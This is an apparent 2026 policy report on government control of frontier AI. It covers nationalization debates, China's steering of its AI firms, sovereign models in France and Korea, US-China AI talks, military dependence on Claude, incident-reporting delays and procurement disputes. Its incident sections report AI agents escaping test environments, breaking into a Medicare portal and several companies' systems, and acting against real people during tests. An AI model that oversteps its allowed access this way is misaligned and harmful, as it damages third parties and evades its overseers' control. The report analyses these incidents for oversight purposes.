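A single project would end the race between American companies, which might give researchers more time for testing, but it would not necessarily slow the race between countries. The Manhattan Project was driven at first by fear of a German bomb, but it continued after Allied intelligence had found, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. After Hiroshima, Stalin gave the Soviet bomb program the highest priority.

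The record on democratic control is also discouraging, at least in wartime. Only a few members of Congress knew what the Manhattan Project was for, and Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president. Oversight improved in 1946, when Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission and created a powerful joint committee to oversee it. That control came from a statute rather than from public ownership, and Congress could write similar rules for private AI companies.

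Government-run projects have a mixed record on speed. Los Alamos tested a bomb 27 months after it opened. More recently, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons planned to finish a $6.5 billion uranium plant in Tennessee in 2025. The plant is now years late and billions of dollars over budget. The wartime project had almost unlimited money, the urgency of war and no commercial rivals for its staff. A peacetime AI project would have to compete with companies that pay researchers in valuable stock. Contractor-run laboratories can pay more than the civil service, but hardly as much as those companies.

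Security rules could also drive away talent. In 1950 the US government revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. It held him under partial house arrest for years, then let him leave for China, where he led the missile program. Frontier AI companies employ many foreign researchers, whom a classified project might exclude. The Cairo Review similarly argues that a nationalized laboratory in China could lose its best people and fall behind, even with access to the state's computers.

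### Where the arguments rest on conjecture

No government has held the only copy of an AI system able to do much of its own officials' work. Critics fear that whoever controlled such a system could use it against political opponents, with fewer employees who could refuse. This is conjecture, but it needs few assumptions. With several private companies, a researcher who objects can move to a competitor, and a company can decline a contract, as Anthropic did. A single state project would remove both checks. Belfield's allied partnership would partly preserve them, since other governments could object, though they might have little power if the United States controlled the chips and the sites.

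Forecasts of how rivals would respond are less certain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that China would not wait for an American Manhattan Project for AI to succeed, and might sabotage it with cyberattacks or even physical strikes on data centers. The Soviet Union responded to the American bomb by building its own rather than by attacking American laboratories, but it had little ability to attack them in the 1940s, whereas China could try a cyberattack today.

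Whether a state project would take more time over safety depends mostly on who runs it. If the American lead is about six months, the project could pause for roughly that long at most without being overtaken. The officials in charge would also have to want a pause. The Department of War's strategy for 2026 treats delay as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, so a project run by the department would probably move at least as fast as the companies do now.

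## How China directs its AI companies, and how Europe seeks suppliers of its own

China's leaders could take over an AI company without the legal obstacles that President Truman faced when he seized the steel mills. So far they have left DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in private hands. The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering". Officials influence what the companies release, who invests in them and which chips they use, but the companies' own engineers build the models.

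### The tools of steering

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the main clearance mechanism for generative AI and notes that developers of large language models also need a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, many of them political. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked, and no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer.

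Beijing therefore openly holds the authority over model releases that the White House says it lacks, but uses it mainly to control information. A national framework from September 2025 does cover hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, but Asia Society finds that no Chinese body both specializes in testing for such risks and has the authority to act on the results. The registration rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally.

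The CAC's cybersecurity reviews are a harsher tool. In 2021 it began reviewing the ride-hailing company Didi, days after Didi sold shares in New York, and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi later left the New York exchange and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion.

Beijing also buys influence through "special management shares", tiny stakes with unusual rights. In 2021 a state-backed firm took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the popular chatbot Doubao, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. The US government's far larger stake in Intel came with no board seat. Private companies must also accommodate Communist Party organizations, which party rules require wherever three or more party members work. A party branch normally has no formal vote on business decisions, but it gives officials a source of information and a way to pass on their wishes.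 Outsiders find it very hard to tell how much a branch changes a particular decision.

State control over computing may matter more as American export controls keep chips scarce. The Cairo Review reports that state-owned companies are building large computing centers, and that the current five-year plan provides for leasing computing power and for a national system to monitor and direct it. The government has also pressed companies to buy Chinese chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China has ordered few of the best Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy under license, according to a November Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

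China's bluntest tools are restrictions on travel and investment. Manus, a startup founded in China that makes an AI agent, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to be bought by Meta for about $2 billion. The Chinese Commerce Ministry opened a review in January 2026, and the authorities reportedly kept two of the founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the deal, even though Manus had moved its headquarters abroad.

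### How the tools combine at DeepSeek

DeepSeek, which grew out of a private hedge fund in Hangzhou, became a national champion in January 2025, when its R1 model nearly matched the best American models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met the premier that month and attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and leading entrepreneurs in February.

DeepSeek then came under closer supervision. In March 2025 The Information reported that its parent company was holding some employees' passports and that provincial officials were screening potential investors. That August the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing even with Huawei engineers on site, so DeepSeek went back to training on Nvidia chips and the model came out late. Its public chatbot avoids certain political questions, as the registration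 rules require.

These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources. If they are right, officials had a say in DeepSeek's staff, investors, hardware and product within about eight months, without needing to own any of the company.

### What military contracts show

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its contract notices, which makes its AI purchasing easier to study. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), published by the Georgetown research center CSET, has the broadest count. CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024, identified 1,560 winners, and looked closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts.

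Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were "nontraditional vendors" that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, or about three each, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*. But eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners were state-owned companies or defense research institutes, and Army Recognition says state groups also lead by contract value. The notices leave out the PLA's secret purchases, and the most sensitive work may well go to its traditional suppliers.

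Private firms do better in newer work. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* examined several hundred tenders from six months of 2025 and found that private firms had won most of the PLA's contracts for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Sunny Cheung, who wrote it, also saw a shift toward Chinese-made chips. Reuters could not confirm that shift or verify all the tenders, but its own review found military affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips (Reuters, carried by the Taipei Times, 2025).

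One of these suppliers, the privately owned hardware maker 100 Trust, has sold AI equipment worth tens of millions of renminbi to the PLA and a state aerospace group. The Jamestown Foundation infers that traditional suppliers could not meet the demand. The PLA has since suspended the company from military procurement for a year for allegedly submitting false bidding documents. Private suppliers are useful to the Chinese military but easily punished, though this penalty was for alleged fraud and not for seeking particular contract terms.

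The PLA seems to want more commercial suppliers. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found the PLA's public requests strikingly specific. They include systems that recognize people by their gait and tools that make or detect deepfakes. CSET thinks the detail is probably meant to attract commercial firms that do not usually sell to the military.

None of this proves that DeepSeek itself works for the PLA. Its weights are public, so a contractor can build a military tool without the company's permission or knowledge. According to the Cairo Review, there is no evidence that China's AI laboratories are deeply involved in military work. The US government disagrees about at least one of them, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), which it put on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernize the Chinese military. For most Chinese laboratories, whether they cooperate with the military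 matters less than it would in the United States. An American company with closed models can refuse a military customer, as Anthropic did, but a company that publishes its weights cannot stop a military from using them.

### Could Beijing simply take over the laboratories?

Beijing probably has the legal and political power to seize an AI company. A 2017 law already requires organizations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and a company that resisted an order from the top leadership would have nowhere to appeal. The Cairo Review lists conditions under which Beijing might go further, such as a crisis over Taiwan or a laboratory that became indispensable while resisting state guidance. Even then, according to the Review, tighter licensing, compulsory government access and partnerships with state companies would probably come before any formal seizure.

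The argument against a state takeover is that China would lose talent and speed. The best evidence is DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei chips, where official pressure on one technical choice apparently delayed a major model. Manus's move to Singapore suggests that founders try to escape such pressure while they can. Private companies have also been delivering what Beijing wants. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 came to the leading American models.

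The argument has limits. A government that can hold people's passports need not worry as much as Washington would about losing its current researchers, although it cannot make them work with enthusiasm or make the next generation choose a state laboratory. State ownership also does not rule out technical success. China built its nuclear weapons and satellites in state institutions, though those programs had no commercial customers to lose.

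Beijing also has less to gain than Washington from taking over its AI companies, because Chinese companies publish most of their leading models and any ministry can download them. Beijing would have more to gain if the companies stopped publishing their best models. A war could also make a takeover more attractive, because controlling current models might then matter more than having better ones a year later. For now, Beijing can get most of the benefits of ownership by directing the companies, with less risk of slowing them down.

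### What foreign customers learned in June 2026

Most countries have no frontier AI company to direct. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off customers in allied countries too, and a contract with Anthropic could not protect them because the US government made the decision.

Access also came back unevenly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that in mid-July Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American users. By then Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defending important software, had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries. Its members outside the United States could see that access to one model did not guarantee access to the next.

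Both the Cairo Review and Asia Society expect the cutoff to make Chinese open models more attractive abroad, since no one in Washington can switch them off. This forecast is plausible, but neither gives adoption figures. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is already courting other countries with open-source AI. But a foreign government that runs a Chinese model also gets the model's trained refusals on political topics and, in DeepSeek's case, weak resistance to malicious requests.

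France has gone furthest in Europe toward having its own AI supplier. In December 2025 its Ministry of the Armed Forces signed a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that trains general-purpose models. The agreement gives all the armed forces, and public bodies such as the atomic energy commission, access to Mistral's models and services. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement, and the systems run on infrastructure that France controls.

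This arrangement gives the French military custody of the models it uses, so neither Lutnick nor a foreign board of directors could withdraw them. In return, the military accepts lower quality, because Mistral's models trail the best American ones. Mistral also trains on Nvidia chips and has American investors, although the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025. If the US government restricted chip sales to France, the existing models would keep working, but their successors might be delayed. France also still depends on a single company, though one subject to French law.

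South Korea held a competition instead. In August 2025 its government chose five teams to build national models and promised them chips and data, planning to eliminate the weaker teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's biggest internet company, because part of Naver's model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The organizers wanted a model that didn't depend on the United States or China, a standard most countries couldn't meet, though the Korean teams still rely on chips from Nvidia, an American company.

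| What a government uses | Who could cut it off | What it still cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| An American model on the company's servers | Washington or the company, within hours | Nearly everything |
| A Chinese open model on its own computers | No one, for the copy it holds | Later versions, and what the developer trained the model to say |
| A domestic model on national computers | No foreign government, for the copy it holds | The supply of American chips for later versions |

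Using a somewhat weaker model for the sake of independence may be acceptable in office work. It is much riskier in cyber defense, where an attacker may have the better model. A sensible government might therefore use American models while it can and keep a domestic or open one ready.

### How each side reads the other

The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic as proof that the US government will not let a private company's values stand in the way of national security. They also point to the Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA and to a former NSA director on OpenAI's board. When heads of American laboratories compare AI to nuclear weapons, the Chinese government may mistake their views for US policy. American analysts make the same mistake about China when they treat every Chinese laboratory as an arm of the state.

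Both readings are partly true. American laboratories do work closely with the military, and Chinese ones could not refuse an order to do so. But each government treats the other's safety measures as war preparations, even when it would defend the same measure at home. The June export controls were meant to keep a dangerous model away from attackers, but Beijing probably saw them as another way to hold China back. Washington would be similarly alarmed if the Chinese state locked up a model's weights.

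Xiao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes how this suspicion turns into policy. After Kimi K3 came out, Washington debated whether Chinese firms had copied American models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. A Chinese government database then listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. But Xiao also recalls that an open model from China's Z.ai helped contain an OpenAI agent that had escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

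### The talks agreed in May 2026

At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The only earlier round, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political officials, so the discussion drifted to trade. Asia Society says that generalists conducted the talks and that neither side brought institutions with both technical skill and authority. The accounts differ on who attended, but both imply that the new talks need experts whose governments will act on what they agree.

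China and the United States held the first new round of their AI dialogue in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

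An alert channel is useful only if someone answers it. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defense secretary tried to call his counterpart on an existing crisis line, but the PLA did not connect the call. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, cites this in the newsletter ChinaTalk as a warning for AI. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said who would staff the new channel or what would follow an alert.

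Chinese negotiators seem to want to settle some of this. In October, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda in a post titled *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. China and the US would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. The account also called for more countries to have a voice.

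MacCarthy and Schonander propose a more modest step, in which experts exchange testing methods and neither side makes concessions. Kimmel's small survey supports their caution. Seven former US officials with experience of such talks rated twelve possible topics and gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. Six people from unofficial expert dialogues were more hopeful on nearly every topic. The former officials have seen more agreements fail, but the dialogue participants may know better which technical problems the two countries share. Exchanging testing methods is the easier first step, though it would not oblige either side to answer the other's calls in a crisis.

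On November 10, Bessent described modest aims for the talks. He expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release and keep people in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) and a fuller version, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the technical talks "a work in progress" and said there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

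Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a meeting. On November 16 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centers abroad. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Trump rejected global AI rules and Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

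Bessent then announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first described these as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions". The second version would not cover most individual strikes, and neither version defines what being involved requires. In 2024 Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which was a much clearer statement on a narrower subject.

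On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the November round as scheduled for that month, and no agreement on the alert channel had been published. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

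## Keeping supply and information flowing in a war or emergency

The export controls of June 2026 cut foreign governments off from Anthropic's best models within hours. Since January, the US military had feared losing access to Claude in the middle of an operation. On February 28 it used Claude in its attack on Iran, a day after President Trump had told the government to stop using the model.

### Claude in the Iran war

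Trump issued his order around the time he was approving the strikes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two people familiar with the military's use of AI, who said American forces used Claude in the weekend attack and were still using it afterwards. The order allowed this because it gave the Pentagon six months to phase the model out.

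Accounts of what Claude did are less certain. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Futurism's *Killer Claude* cites a Washington Post report that Palantir's Maven system, which includes Claude, produced coordinates for missile strikes and ranked them by importance. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described milder tasks to CBS News, such as summarizing documents and making supply chains more efficient.

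The targeting reports come from newspapers' sources, not the Pentagon, which has not said exactly how it used Claude. The reports are consistent enough to make it likely that Claude helped identify targets. Outsiders cannot tell how often Claude's suggestions were wrong, how closely officers checked them, or how much of Maven's output came from other software.

Michael explained the Pentagon's alarm on a podcast in the first week of the war. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the military used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a threat to the Pentagon's access. He imagined that "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one", which would have put troops at risk. Until shortly before the war, Claude was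 the only model of its kind on classified systems, so the Pentagon had no substitute. Anthropic could not have shut down an installed copy, but Claude could have refused a task because of its training.

### How the phase-out went

On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer set a 180-day deadline, which ran to about September 1. The D.C. Circuit noted that by April 8 the Pentagon had canceled Anthropic's contracts and begun to remove Claude. Sources had told the news site Defense One that replacing the model could take three months or longer, CBS News reports. In late October, almost eight months after Trump's order, the Pentagon was reportedly still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

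A court in San Francisco paused one of the two designations in March, which may have caused some of that delay. But even the original estimate of three months is far too long for a commander who loses a model during a battle. The installed copies kept working through the worst of the dispute.

The war also influenced the appeals court. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether to suspend the remaining designation while the case went on, which depended partly on which side would suffer more in the meantime. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They weighed this against the burden of making the military "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor" during a conflict, and they called a suspension "a substantial judicial imposition on military operations".

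In the order, the judges treated the war only as a reason to favor the government. But the Pentagon was relying on Claude in that war and had given itself six months to stop, so a few more weeks of dealings with Anthropic would probably have done little harm. Removing a working model during a war is also risky, which the judges did not discuss. They could fairly have replied that the Pentagon is better placed to judge that risk and had chosen to take it.

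The order suggests that a court will rarely keep a supplier's contract in force during a war while it decides whether the government acted lawfully. The judges instead offered Anthropic a faster hearing, but they did not rule until September 25, after the Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude had passed.

### What assured access requires

Assured access means a government has a guarantee that a system it relies on will not disappear or change when the government needs it. The Pentagon has mostly worried about what a supplier might do, but in 2026 American agencies lost access to Claude models at least twice because of their own government's orders. This happened in February and again in June, when White House limits cut parts of the NSA off from Mythos 5. A guarantee that bound only the supplier would not have prevented either loss.

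Several measures can protect access, each against a different failure.

| Measure | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model on government computers | The supplier or its cloud provider stops the service | Chips and staff to run it, and one more place from which a spy could steal the weights |
| A fixed version | An update changes the model's behavior during an operation | The military goes without improvements and keeps known faults |
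| Notice before changes, with time to test | A new version arrives that nobody has tried on military tasks | Slower updates |
| Several suppliers | One company's refusal, failure or exclusion stops the work | Clearances, technical integration and staff training for each |
| Tested replacements | The backup exists on paper but cannot do the job | Computing and staff time to run a second model regularly |
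| An exit period | The contract ends before a substitute is ready | Two parties that no longer trust each other must keep working together |

A copy of a model on government computers gives the strongest protection against losing access, but it loses value as newer models are released. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind closed ones in cyber work, then after about six months a copy of the best closed model will be no better at that work than a model anyone can download for free. The government still needs either a supplier willing to deliver the next model or a way to manage with an open one.

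A fixed version of the model addresses Michael's worry about refusals better than a promise from the supplier would, because testers can search for refusals on realistic military tasks before an operation, and officers then use that same model. A model's answers vary somewhat even when its weights stay the same, so testers would have to repeat each task many times. The Pentagon also wants new models within 30 days of release. It could get them and still have a tested version to rely on by running the old version alongside the new one until the new one passes its tests. The supplier would still have to report serious faults in the old version at once, and the military would decide whether to keep using it.

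Michael's remedy was to have more suppliers. He said on the podcast that he wanted every company on identical terms because "I need redundancy". But identical terms do not make the models interchangeable, because analysts learn which questions a particular model handles well and engineers build software around how it behaves. Michael acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" partly because it sent engineers to work with its customers, which its competitors had done less aggressively.

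Suppliers can also fail at the same time, because most of them rent computers from the same few cloud companies and their staff share many of the same objections. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned a week into the war over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses that Anthropic had refused. One resignation does not endanger a contract, but a use that drove away many of one company's engineers might do the same at other companies. An open-weight model on military computers would protect best against such shared failures, though it would be a weaker product.

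A backup model is worth little until someone has tested it. An intelligence unit that uses one model to summarize intercepted messages could give a second model the same messages every week and have analysts compare the summaries without knowing which model wrote them. Every few months, it could also switch off the main model for a day and record how long the unit takes to get back to normal. These tests would be expensive, so the military would need to reserve them for work that cannot stop. The military and the supplier could also use the results to work out how long an exit period has to be. When Hegseth and Trump set their deadlines in February, neither cited any measurement of how long a replacement would take.

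An exit clause would have to apply whichever side ended the contract. During the exit period, the supplier could keep fixing security flaws and supporting existing uses, while the government kept paying as before and added no use that the supplier had excluded. The supplier would give up the ability to withdraw immediately from a war it objected to. The government would have to keep working with a company it distrusted, as it did with Anthropic anyway, but would have less reason to use compulsory powers such as the Defense Production Act.

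### What governments can tell companies

Supply also depends on information, and some of the most useful information about threats to AI companies is secret. An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign spy service wants a model's weights, which employees it has approached or which servers it is using. The company sees strange logins and suspicious customer accounts that the agency may not be able to see. Each may need the other's information to recognize an attack.

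Officials reportedly suspected in June that someone in China had access to Mythos, but Anthropic says they did not tell the company. Anthropic therefore could not search its records for the intruder or close the account. The officials may have wanted to protect a source, but an agency can usually do that and still share an account name or server address, as long as it doesn't reveal how it got the information.

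Security clearances solve only part of this problem. A cleared employee can hear a secret warning but cannot repeat it to uncleared colleagues, who may include the engineer able to fix the flaw. Frontier companies also employ many foreigners, whom an agency may be unable to clear. The agency therefore has to write a less secret version that the company can act on, as the nuclear weapons agency did with its list of warning signs for Anthropic's filter. Companies also have to apply for clearance early, since the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for its Top Secret clearance.

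Model weights are a more attractive target for theft in wartime, when a stolen model could help an enemy at once. Military copies add to the risk because a thief needs only the least protected copy. A supplier that shares its weights therefore has reason to ask how the government will guard them, and the government has reason to help protect the originals.

Two urgent warnings in 2026 reached governments through unsuitable channels. In June Amazon's chief executive mentioned the bypass of Fable 5's filters to White House officials during a call about something else. In September OpenAI reported a break-in to an Australian agency by writing to an inbox for tips from the public. A better system would give the company and the government each a named contact and a deputy, on call at all hours, with a secure line. The company's contact would need authority to suspend a model or an account, and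 the government's would need to be able to bring in technical testers the same day.

Officials called Anthropic on June 12 but, by the company's account, did not explain the threat, so a phone line alone would not have been enough. If they had sent Amazon's report with that first call, Anthropic could have started its comparison with older models the same afternoon.

*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, recommends exploring staff exchanges with frontier companies. Officials who had worked at one would know whom to call and understand what they were told. In the United States, having worked at a frontier company can end a government career, as it reportedly did for Collin Burns at CAISI.

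### OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal

The agent incidents of 2026 tested how quickly companies tell governments when something goes wrong. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the most important case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

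OpenAI's security team recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of past training and test runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information.

The Australian government then lost more time. Services Australia's staff checked the inbox once a day and first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard of it only nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, adds that the agency first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. The acting prime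 minister had met Sam Altman earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the matter.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated September 28, OpenAI apologized for its models' access to agencies' systems and for its response. It had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a full account, but conceded that it should have shared early findings sooner. It also named the four agencies affected and set up a local taskforce on cyber risk, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

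### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from a test environment, the episode that affected Hugging Face. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, suspended all its cyber tests that day and had identified three break-ins by July 24. It told the affected organizations on July 27. The earliest break-in dated from April.

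Anthropic disclosed the incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the models could reach the internet because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, an outside firm that helped test them. The victims had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, blames weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, added a fourth break-in, from January, which the first search of about 141,000 test records had missed. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation group.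 The company then searched about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found nothing else as serious.

| Incident | Break-in | Company found it | Victims told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | By August 12 | September 10 | By September 24 |
| Anthropic, first three | April or later | By July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |
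| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |

### What a reporting duty would have changed

OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach by email 84 days after it happened. The company took up to 55 days to notice the breach, and sent the email 29 days after recording it internally. A reporting deadline normally starts when a company discovers an incident, so it could have shortened only those 29 days.

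Applied to this case, New York's 72-hour limit would have required notice by August 15, almost four weeks earlier, and California's 15-day limit would have required it by August 27. Services Australia could then have fixed the flaw sooner, leaving less time for a criminal to find it. The actual harm seems to have been small, so earlier notice would mainly have reduced the risk of something worse. In a war, early notice could matter far more, because an unexplained break-in to a government system may look like an enemy attack.

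Neither state's law would necessarily have applied. New York's had not taken effect. California's focuses on death, injury and catastrophic harm, and requires companies to report to a state office. A useful reporting duty would have to cover any unauthorized access by an AI agent, even if it caused no damage, and require a report to the government of the affected country. It would also have to let companies send a short first notice and add details later, which would remove OpenAI's reason for waiting.

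A deadline for notifying victims would not have sped up Anthropic's first three notices, because Anthropic sent them within about three days of finding the break-ins. But it had taken about three months to find the earliest break-in and around seven to find the fourth. Both companies searched their records thoroughly only after the Hugging Face incident. Lawmakers would achieve more by requiring developers to watch for internet access during tests and to keep and search their records. They would also need to make developers responsible for tests run by contractors such as Irregular. Government testers need the same duty, since Mythos 5 acted against real people during a test run by UK AISI.

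PM&C found that Australia's procedures work well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognize a novel incident of this kind. An earlier email would have gone to the same inbox. PM&C called OpenAI's initial disclosure inadequate in timing and method, but described the company's later cooperation as constructive.

Australia accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on November 10, including one that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting it created no duty to report and set no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

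Two of the recommendations could work against each other. One is to protect companies that report incidents and near misses, modeled on Australian rules that limit how officials can use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. The other is to explore making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. The AI researcher Toby Walsh favors criminal liability for the people in charge because, he says, these companies are almost too rich to fine. But an executive who might face prosecution has a reason to report late and say little. Parliament could reduce that problem by treating a prompt, full report as evidence of reasonable steps, and by punishing concealment more severely than the accident.

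### Crisis exercises

In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, ran a four-hour tabletop exercise with AI companies at a Microsoft office in Virginia. More than 50 specialists from government and industry talked through a simulated security incident in an AI system and practiced sharing information about it. CISA held a second exercise that September and drew on both to write a playbook, published in January 2025, that sets out what companies can voluntarily report and how the agency will pass it on.

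These exercises produced a procedure, but they are weak evidence that it would work in a crisis, because all the participants had come to cooperate. In a real crisis, a company might be suing the government, as Anthropic was during the Iran war, or might fear that a report would lead to an order against its product. The playbook also covers threats to AI systems, with little about what a military would do if it suddenly had to replace one.

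A harder exercise could begin with a model that starts refusing requests during an operation, while officials and the company disagree about the cause. Organizers could record how long the first warning takes to reach someone with authority, whether the backup model can do the work, and which facts each side withholds on its lawyers' advice. Such games could cheaply reveal practical faults, such as a security inbox that staff open only once a day. However, players would know that no lives or contracts were at stake, and a few games could not show how likely a breakdown is.

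## Ways to settle disputes and limit retaliation

Backup models and crisis contacts can keep supply going during a dispute, but they do not settle it. In both major American disputes of 2026, officials acted before the company had seen the evidence against it, and final court rulings came months later or not at all. Lawyers, trade associations and think tanks have proposed protections for companies, mostly drawn from older areas of law such as debarment and foreign investment review. Companies would owe duties in return, since a supplier can also misuse its position.

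### Separating the buyer from the regulator

An official who is stuck in a negotiation with a company should not also decide whether that company threatens national security. The Pentagon's rules assign that risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael wrote the one on Anthropic while he was negotiating with the company. Having a different official in the department write it would have provided only modest protection, because both officials would report to Secretary Hegseth.

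The 2018 supply-chain law created an outside body, the Federal Acquisition Security Council. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, distinguishes two procedures under that law. To issue a broad order excluding or removing a product, officials must consult the council, weigh a list of safety and security factors, and give the supplier 30 days' notice. A single agency head can decide on a "covered procurement action". Hegseth used this easier procedure but applied it to all of Anthropic's products and all of the Pentagon's purchases. Congress could require the council's consent whenever an agency shuts an American company out of all its contracts. But the council's members work for the same president as the agency heads, and President Trump had announced his decision before the Pentagon finished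 its paperwork.

For release decisions, the equivalent step would be to move CAISI out of the Commerce Department, which also imposes export controls.

### Notice and a chance to reply

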